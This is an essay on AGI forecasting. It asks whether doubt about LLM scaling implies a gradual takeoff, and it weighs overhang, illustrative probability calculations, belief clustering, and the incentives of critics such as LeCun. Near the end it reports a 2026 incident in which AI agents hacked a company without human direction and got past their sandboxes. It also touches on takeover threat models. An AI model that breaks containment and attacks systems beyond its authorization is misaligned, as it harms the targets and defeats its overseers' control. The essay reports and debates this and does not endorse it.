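We normally judge how close AGI is by watching the best AI systems improve. If a different kind of AI will reach AGI first, we are watching the wrong systems. Language models could stall for a decade while a small group made rapid progress on their replacement, or they could improve every month and we still wouldn't know how close the replacement was.

Gradualists reply that the new method will have weaker versions too. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky objected that an earlier system with 95 percent of the technology needn't have even 10 percent of the effect. He asked for the company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, or the nearly complete forerunner of Bitcoin that handled a tenth as many transactions. But he and Christiano were partly arguing about what usually happens, which a few striking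 examples can't establish. Amazon and Bitcoin also grew large because users attract more users, which can leave a slightly worse rival with almost nothing, but an AI that does 95 percent of a job well doesn't have that problem.

Byrnes has a more specific reason to expect little warning. AI companies sell their models partly to pay for larger ones. A team that needed only a few chips could manage without customers, and he thinks its engineers would rather improve the system than turn an early version into a product. This argument depends on his very low estimate of the computing power required. If the new method needed a large data center, its developers would have to impress investors, and the public would hear about it.

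### Whether a surplus turns into a jump

A surplus of chips can't cause a jump by itself, because copying a new AI makes a jump larger only if the AI is already far better than the old one. AI Impacts compares copying an AI to releasing a new audio player. Millions of people can install the program the same day, but little changes because they already had one that was only slightly worse. Similarly, a million copies of a new AI would matter little if they replaced a million copies of something nearly as good.

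So the answer depends heavily on how much one idea can add. According to AI Impacts, if intelligence comes from a single algorithm that we already have, we may only need more hardware, and progress should normally be smooth. If we don't have it yet, we might expect a jump when somebody finds it. A believer in scaling can take the first view, but a skeptic who thinks one idea is missing has to take the second, unless early versions of the idea work badly. AI Impacts doubts that even finding a missing algorithm would cause a jump, because few of the many simple things people have invented have caused one.

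The history of other technologies is a partial test. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs for technologies that stopped improving because of an outside event and then caught up rapidly. The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and there was little progress until 1963. Jet engines had improved enormously in the meantime, and once drivers could put them in cars, they broke the record repeatedly within two years, but it didn't quite return to the prewar trend.

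AI Impacts found no good examples of technologies catching up after a pause. But it wanted to know what would happen if governments banned AI progress and later lifted the ban, so it excluded technologies that had stalled for technical reasons. Those stalls are closer to what scaling skeptics predict, and two of the excluded technologies did catch up. Progress in particle accelerators slowed as each design reached its limits, then sped up when physicists found a new one. The capacity of optical cables also stalled, then rose rapidly back to its old trend.

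The cables are evidence that many missing parts don't guarantee a gradual arrival. Most generations of cable needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once, which delayed it and made the improvement more rapid when it came. LeCun's long list of missing parts could have the same effect if the parts are useful only in combination.

It also matters whether a new method catches up with the old trend or resumes from where the old method stopped. If language models stalled for ten years, full catch-up would mean making ten years of missed progress almost at once. Alexander expects progress simply to resume. AI Impacts thinks the result would fall between the two, because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one. If each tenfold increase took six months, using up a surplus of 4.7 powers of ten would take a little over two years. At three months each, it would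 take about 14 months.

The surplus could also shrink. Because AI companies buy so many of the most advanced chips, a long stall in AI could reduce the demand for better ones, and investors and talented researchers might leave the field. If companies retired a fifth of their chips every year and replaced none of them, they would have about a tenth left after ten years:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

That is a loss of one power of ten, which would eliminate the surplus on Greenblatt's figures but leave most of it on Byrnes's. The example is also extreme, because language models already do a lot of paid work and companies would keep buying chips to run them even if the models never improved again.

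### What a longer wait makes possible

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, disagrees with Sandberg and Shulman. It expects a slower takeoff if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045 rather than in 2027.

One of its reasons is that AI can help improve AI in several ways, such as writing better software, designing better chips and building more chip factories. Software changes fastest, and AI will probably automate software work first. If an explosion hasn't happened by 2045, it is more likely to depend on factories, which take years to build. This is a good argument if better software has already been tried and found insufficient. But if language models turned out to be poor at inventing new methods, we would still know little about what a different kind of AI could do with software.

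Forethought's other reason is that if each improvement in AI is difficult, AGI will take longer to reach and AI will also improve more slowly afterwards. This is right if the difficulty is spread across many improvements. If most of it lies in finding one missing idea, Sandberg and Shulman are right instead. Suppose AGI is forty years away because it needs twenty improvements that take two years each. The last five will take ten years, so takeoff will probably be gradual. Now suppose it is forty years away because one idea takes 39 years to find and everything else takes one. The wait is the same, but takeoff is sudden because only a year of work remains once the idea is found.

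A long wait also allows more partial successes. Companies might sell robots with simple world models, or assistants that retrain themselves every month. Each would give researchers practice and use some of the surplus chips. AI Impacts gives a more general reason to expect this. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful if its bullets went slightly faster than 500 meters a second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, perhaps making guns that cost nearly a hundred times as much, so buyers wouldn't see a sudden improvement in value for money.

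The gun example works because everyone knows what they want to build and roughly how. Continual learning is fairly similar, since companies know why they want it and can already try clumsy versions. This makes Patel's forecast of early, imperfect products quite believable. Companies can't invest in an undiscovered brain algorithm in the same way.

If AGI arrived later, people would also have longer to adapt. Forethought expects governments and companies to be better prepared after using AI for decades, and more scientists would have worked on making it safe. This would help society cope with a sudden jump in capabilities, but it wouldn't make one less likely.

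### A calculation with invented numbers

We can now put the two sides together. The numbers below are invented, and a jump means a takeoff of less than two years. Suppose its probability is:

- 0.3 if scaling works;
- 0.05 if scaling fails because many parts are missing;
- 0.5 if scaling fails because one core idea is missing.

Let *q* be the chance that only one core idea is missing, given that scaling fails. Then:

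chance of a jump if scaling fails = 0.5*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) = 0.05 + 0.45*q*

| Chance that one core idea is missing (*q*) | Chance of a jump if scaling fails | Compared with 30% if scaling works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | Lower |
| 0.2 | 14% | Lower |
| 5/9 (about 0.56) | 30% | The same |
| 0.7 | 36.5% | Higher |
| 1 | 50% | Higher |

With *q* at 0.2, the failure of scaling makes a jump less than half as likely. With *q* at 0.7, it makes a jump somewhat more likely. The break-even point comes from setting the two chances equal:

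0.05 + 0.45*q* = 0.3, so *q* = 0.25 / 0.45 = 5/9

The result depends mostly on *q*. If *q* is 0.2, the chance of a jump rises to only 24 percent, still below 30, even if a core idea would make a jump certain. If *q* is 0.7, the chance stays above 30 percent even if a jump is impossible when many parts are missing. The figure of 0.05 may be too low, since several parts can arrive together, as they did with the optical cables. Raising it to 0.2 lowers the break-even value of *q* from 5/9 to 1/3.

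The comparison also depends on the chance of a jump if scaling works. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), another Forethought paper, estimates about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. If scaling gave an even chance of an explosion, the chance of a jump would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as the invented figure, though three years of progress may be less than a full takeoff. Someone who thought an explosion 90 percent likely would get 0.54. For that person, the failure of scaling would make a jump less likely whatever *q* was, because even a single missing idea gives only a 0.5 chance of one.

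Doubt about scaling should therefore push people toward gradual arrival most strongly if they had expected language models to improve themselves explosively. Most of the critics in this report never expected that. Suppose one of them gives a jump only a 10 percent chance if scaling works. If the other figures stay the same, the failure of scaling makes a jump more likely whenever *q* is above 1/9. A critic like Chollet would want to lower the other figures too, since he expects friction under any method. But then a jump is unlikely mainly because of that friction, and his doubt about scaling adds little.

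Skeptics are also rarely certain that scaling will fail. If *q* is 0.2, someone who goes from 50 to 90 percent confidence that it will fail should lower the chance of a jump from 22 percent to about 16. If *q* is 0.7, the same change should raise the chance from 33 percent to 36. The chance of a jump depends much less on how confident someone is that scaling will fail than on how many ideas they think are missing.

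The evidence on *q* is mixed. AI Impacts mentions that evolution found intelligence relatively quickly, which is one reason to think it may be simple. But today's models needed a series of discoveries, from neural networks to step-by-step reasoning, and a replacement might need several more. Chollet's 10,000 lines imply a high *q*, while LeCun's long list implies a low one, so on these numbers LeCun's doubt does support a gradual arrival, provided that the parts are useful separately.

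The rapid progress of language models should probably raise *q*, because a single idea is more likely to supply all the missing abilities when fewer are missing. In 2024 a skeptic could reasonably have said that language models lacked reasoning, planning, control of robots and the ability to master unfamiliar games. By the end of 2026 they had a good deal of all four, and the most convincing gaps left were learning on the job and skilled physical work.

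## Social and rhetorical reasons the two beliefs go together

Doubt about scaling gives LeCun some reason to expect AGI to arrive gradually but gives Chollet almost none, so logic only partly explains why critics hold both beliefs. The critics also argue publicly against particular opponents and about particular laws, and some run companies. Any of these circumstances could link the two beliefs.

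### Why unrelated opinions cluster

In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis described a pattern in the debate over banning nuclear tests. People who favored a ban believed that testing was a serious medical danger, that it wouldn't lead to much better weapons, and that it caused international tension. Opponents usually disagreed on all three points. But the health effects of testing have nothing to do with its military value, so many people should have had mixed opinions. Jervis called this pattern "belief overkill." Once people lean toward a decision, they adjust their other beliefs until none of them counts against it.

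Baron (2009), in *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments*, tested for this tendency by having 171 people compare pairs of invented candidates. One candidate took the conservative side on a moral issue such as abortion and the liberal side on an unrelated issue such as taxes, and the other did the reverse. Anyone with conventional party views should have agreed with each candidate on one issue, but participants reported such a conflict only a third of the time. Their opinions on the moral issue also affected their judgments on the other issue, by about 0.09 points on a five-point scale for each point of difference. The effect in the other direction was only 0.01. Some people never reported a conflict and others always did, so belief overkill seems to be real but weak on average, and much stronger in some people than in others.

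Opinions can also come in packages. *The structure of mass political belief systems* (Bentall, Zavlis et al., 2025) describes an older theory by the political scientist Philip Converse about why this happens. Some opinions are logically connected, since nobody can consistently demand more spending, lower taxes and a balanced budget. Others may share a psychological cause. Authoritarian attitudes, for instance, might explain why people who want a larger military budget often support the death penalty. Alternatively, influential people may have combined the ideas before spreading them. The packages differ between countries, which suggests that logic isn't responsible for them. For example, social conservatives in the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe tend to hold left-wing economic views.

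Bentall and colleagues surveyed 2,058 British adults about 18 policies and found that opinions were more closely connected on the left and the right than in the center. Converse expected the closest connections among leaders and activists, who spend years removing contradictions from their views. Well-known AI critics are in a similar position, so their beliefs may fit together much more neatly than those of an ordinary researcher who doubts scaling.

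None of this research was about AI. *An agent-based model of multi-dimensional opinion dynamics and opinion alignment* (2020) uses simulated people to study how initially random opinions could become aligned, without assuming any connection between the issues. If that can happen, we shouldn't take a strong correlation between two beliefs as evidence that one supports the other.

### Opponents who make both claims

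The companies that promote scaling also issue many of the warnings about takeoff. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at Davos that AI models would soon replace the work of all software developers, according to Fortune (2026). In September he called on the AI industry to "slow the pace," as The Korea Herald's *AI acceleration* (2026) reports. A critic who thinks Amodei exaggerates what the models can do can also dismiss his warning, because the industry has no need to slow down if takeoff isn't coming.

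LeCun often answers both claims at once. While still at Meta, he wrote that Amodei was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems," according to The Decoder. In June 2026, at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris, he called people who think scaling leads to superintelligence "LLM pilled" and hypnotized. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he then accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal.

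LeCun was even harsher in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called Amodei "completely deluded" and later "crazy." He also called effective altruism "super toxic" and said its followers in AI companies suffered from paranoia. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has devoted much of its effort to the risks of AI. Amodei has attended its events but denies being a follower, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views.

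Eleven days later in Seoul, LeCun expressed both of his beliefs in one reply to a journalist's question about slowing AI down. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports him as saying that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He added that AI evolves gradually across many fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and take over. In a short reply, the two remarks sound like a single argument, but the first concerns language models and the second would have to cover everything that replaces them.

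LeCun may state the two beliefs together because the same people oppose both, but that isn't necessarily why he holds them. His reasons for expecting gradual progress, such as rapid copying and the number of missing parts, don't depend on what Amodei thinks. He also condemned the US government's decision to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, comparing it to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). A belief in open access to knowledge explains that better than hostility to Anthropic does.

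His opponents don't all make both claims, either, though a critic who treats the AI companies as one camp will miss this. At the same Davos meeting, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and oversees its language models, said that today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

### One word for two claims

The word "hype" lets skeptics dismiss promises and warnings about AI together. The journalist Bode (2026) did something similar in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, after a researcher left Anthropic because he feared that AI could kill everyone. Bode attributed the danger to "software automation" and called the press's interest in it a misdirection from the failure of American regulators. Readers who see AI as ordinary software don't need a separate argument about whether AGI is near or how suddenly it would come.

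Byrnes's position, that language models will fail but their replacement will arrive suddenly, takes much longer to explain. People who believe in scaling reject the first half, and people who dismiss the whole subject as hype reject the second. In *Foom & Doom 1* he imagines a reader deciding that his weird premise naturally led to a weird conclusion, and asking why anyone should read another 15,000 words. He doesn't expect to convert many skeptical readers and hopes mainly to show that his story is coherent.

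LeCun also has a simple version of a more complicated position. In May 2026 he told Axios that AI was "just another set of tools that makes us more efficient" (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). That fairly summarizes how he sees language models, but not what he expects from their replacements, since he thinks machines will eventually match people in every domain. Someone who hears only the short version won't learn that he has a theory about what happens between today's tools and those machines.

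Dismissing both the sales talk and the warnings as "hype" also creates a difficulty. In May LeCun advised people not to listen to chief executives because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell." In October he called Amodei's and Altman's talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine." If the warnings are such bad marketing, the wish to sell products is a poor explanation for them. LeCun can avoid a contradiction by saying that executives exaggerate their products' abilities for money but sincerely believe the warnings, and he does seem to think Amodei is sincere. But then he needs a separate argument against the warnings, because the charge of hype applies only to the sales talk.

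Journalists may be partly responsible for the two beliefs appearing together, because they ask about extinction and have room for only a sentence or two of the answer. In longer interviews, LeCun separates the issues and gives several arguments about each. That is a good reason to doubt that messaging explains much of what he believes, though messaging probably affects what the public thinks skeptics believe.

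### The policies that gradual arrival supports

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, the ability to adapt quickly to harm that nobody predicted. This policy suits a gradual arrival because adapting takes time. They openly connect their forecast to their politics. In their guide to AI as Normal Technology, they call the thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction," since they think people's choices can still produce very different futures.

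In his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan argues that many defenses against superintelligence would require companies and governments to concentrate power, which would make society less resilient. He also says nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in a few hands, would make shocks "much more sudden when they do occur." If that is right, the speed of change depends partly on policy, and people who prepare for a sudden shock by restricting AI could help cause one.

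Anyone who strongly dislikes drastic measures has a motive to consider a sudden arrival unlikely. Suppose that strict worldwide limits on AI would cost society 10 units and would prevent a disaster costing 200 that could happen only if AGI arrived suddenly. The limits are worth their cost if:

chance of the disaster × 200 > 10, or chance > 5 percent

Someone who thinks the chance is 8 percent but hates the limits faces an unpleasant choice, which she can avoid if she can persuade herself that the chance is 2 percent. Someone who already wanted to restrict AI companies is tempted to raise an estimate of 2 percent to 8. Jervis's test-ban debaters had much the same motive for deciding that the tests were both unhealthy and useless.

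But people who have concluded for other reasons that change will be gradual ought to prefer resilience, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the forecast or the policy preference came first. Narayanan and Kapoor do at least look for policies that don't depend on their forecast. In the guide they say they are working on a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, and that common ground on policy matters more to them than agreement about the future. Doubting scaling also doesn't commit anyone to light regulation, since Marcus expects a long wait for AGI and still wants AI regulated the way drugs are.

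### What a founder gains

LeCun has a financial interest in what people believe about language models. In June 2026 he warned of a "big bubble explosion" at AI companies unless they raised their prices. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, notes that he was raising $1 billion for a competing approach. In Seoul that October, he presented AMI Labs' world models as the answer to language models' limits and said that Korea's manufacturers could help develop these world models (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

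Investors have a reason to fund LeCun's AMI Labs if language models are a dead end, and if their replacement is easy to control, regulators have a reason to leave it alone. LeCun would gain very little by adding that the replacement might surpass humanity within a year, before anybody was ready. But suddenness by itself could be good for business, and at VivaTech he described AMI's aim as "leapfrogging." So his commercial interest gives him a clearer reason to call his technology safe than to say it will arrive gradually.

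In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, the philosopher Worsnip gives the example of a billionaire who studies economic policy and concludes that income tax is theft. The billionaire is sincere and his arguments are fairly sophisticated, but the conclusion suits him so well that we should suspect his interests influenced it. Worsnip says this influence is usually indirect, since people can't just decide to believe what they like. He also thinks that someone who notices that a belief is suspiciously convenient should usually become less confident in it.

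LeCun held both beliefs in 2024, before AMI Labs existed, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. He then worked for Meta, which had spent heavily on its Llama language models, so his doubts about the method weren't convenient for his employer. His opposition to restrictions on open models was more convenient, and he had argued inside the company for releasing Llama 2 openly. He probably founded AMI Labs because of what he believed about language models, though running it could still make him slower to change his mind.

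Other people in the debate also have a stake in the answer, and distrusting everyone whose career depends on it would leave hardly any experts. Chollet is building a replacement for language models at Ndea. Byrnes works on making brain-like AI safe, and his work would matter less if such AI arrived slowly and harmlessly. Amodei's company sells language models.

### Who gets called a skeptic

In everyday use, the label "skeptic" depends more on how alarmed or excited someone sounds than on what they think of scaling. Byrnes doubts language models at least as much as Marcus does, but he calls himself a "foom & doomer," which most people would hear as the opposite of a skeptic. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom the press often treats as skeptics, ask readers of their guide not to think of them that way. They say their view could seem skeptical only inside the "Silicon Valley bubble," because they expect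 AI to have effects as profound as electricity's.

This can make the pairing look much stronger than it is. Imagine 100 researchers who doubt scaling, of whom 70 expect a gradual arrival and 30 a sudden one. Suppose that journalists call 60 percent of the gradualists skeptics, but only 10 percent of the others:

70 × 0.6 = 42 gradualists

30 × 0.1 = 3 who expect a sudden arrival

42 / 45 ≈ 93 percent

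In this made-up example, a reader who knows only the people called skeptics would conclude that 93 percent of those who doubt scaling are gradualists, when the true figure is 70 percent. The real effect could be much smaller. People who doubt scaling and expect a sudden jump may simply be rare. Byrnes thinks that over 95 percent of people working on AI safety expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence, which would leave few people like him even in the field that worries most about takeoff.

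### The bundle on the other side

People who expect AGI soon also tend to believe that scaling will work, that it will work within a few years, and that AI will then improve very quickly. Zvi Mowshowitz covered all three in one sentence of *AI #195* (November 2026), writing that if trends continued, superintelligent AI researchers, and perhaps even AI able to overthrow governments, might arrive within a year. He immediately added that this might not happen.

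The beliefs that AGI will come soon and that it will come suddenly are more logically connected than the skeptics' two beliefs. If language models get good enough to do AI research, they could both bring AGI forward and shorten the takeoff. But neither outcome is guaranteed, and OpenAI's position in 2023 roughly combined a short timeline with a gradual takeoff.

Byrnes noticed a habit that looks more like belief overkill. If he asks other safety researchers directly whether AI might need an important change of method before superintelligence, they say that of course it might, but they answer his other questions about the future as if no such change will happen. He also says they laugh that anyone used to believe in a small team's sudden breakthrough, a common picture in AI safety ten or twenty years ago, instead of asking whether it is true. The field's usual package of beliefs has therefore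 changed a great deal, as political packages do, though the success of language models was a good reason for some of the change.

Skeptics complain of similar treatment, saying that people with short timelines usually bring up LeCun to mock him, without considering his arguments. Some surely do, but Alexander and his colleagues answered Narayanan and Kapoor at length, and Greenblatt worked through Byrnes's essay in detail. LeCun says that believers in scaling have been hypnotized, which does not address their evidence.

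Narayanan and Kapoor write that, on both sides, assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of reading evidence support one another and "form a tight bundle within each worldview." For example, people can interpret a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without human direction, to fit what they already believe. To someone who fears a takeoff, it looks like an early loss of control. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked and that the engineers had built leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

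They also warn that anyone who mixes parts of their view with parts of *AI 2027* risks an inconsistent "hodgepodge." That may be true of some mixtures, but later in the same guide they say that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, and that readers can coherently accept one set without the other. If so, the parts of their view are less closely connected than their warning implies. A person could even accept their forecast for hospitals and Byrnes's forecast for AI without contradicting herself.

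### When a campaign against language models helps their replacement

Slogans against language models can unite people who want opposite things. Some campaigners fear that the models will become superintelligent, while researchers like LeCun think the models are a dead end and want to build something better. Byrnes imagines these researchers telling the campaigners, "I don't like LLMs either! Clearly we are on the same team!"

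He thinks the alliance is dangerous. In his view, AGI will come from researchers who experiment with small models and publish their results openly, and criticizing giant data centers does nothing to discourage them. Nearly everyone he can think of who does this kind of research already describes it with words that suggest safety, such as "controllability," "robustness" or "interpretability." He believes most of them have sincerely fooled themselves and will go on to fool their colleagues and regulators. LeCun's claim that his designs will be easier to control than language models fits this description.

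The researchers could also be right that a system that plans toward explicit goals would be easier to control than a chatbot, in which case campaigners would have reason to support it. Byrnes's warning depends on his belief that the replacement will be more powerful and harder to make safe. But his point about the campaign holds even for someone who is unsure about that. A law that limits only large language models would not restrict their replacement, and if money and talent moved to the replacement as a result, it could arrive sooner.

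The alliance also makes it easier to avoid the question of takeoff. Campaigners and rival researchers can agree that language models are bad without discussing what should come next or how fast it might improve, which many of them would disagree about.

### What a social explanation can't show

A belief can have a bad origin and still be true. Even if LeCun expected AGI to arrive gradually only because the idea annoyed Amodei, it still might, and his argument about computing power would be just as good. But we would have less reason to trust his opinion when we can't judge the argument ourselves.

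Suppose we start out thinking that a gradual arrival has an even chance. An expert with nothing to gain would predict one 80 percent of the time if it were true and 30 percent of the time if it were false. An expert with a strong interest in the answer would predict it 95 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent if it were false. After hearing each of them predict a gradual arrival, we should put its chance at:

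disinterested expert: 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.30) ≈ 73 percent

interested expert: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54 percent

When an expert benefits from saying that AGI will arrive gradually, their opinion is very weak evidence for the claim, but it isn't evidence against it. People who respond "he would say that, wouldn't he?" often treat a convenient claim as probably false.

Social explanations are also too easy to produce. One could explain away a skeptic's belief in a sudden arrival by saying that frightening predictions attract attention and funding for safety research. If we can explain either belief equally well this way, we learn little about why a particular person holds one of them. An anonymous survey asking researchers about both scaling and takeoff would be a better test, because they would have no opponent to answer or investor to reassure. If doubt about scaling and belief in a gradual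 arrival went together much less often in the survey than in interviews, rhetoric and self-interest would probably account for part of the difference.
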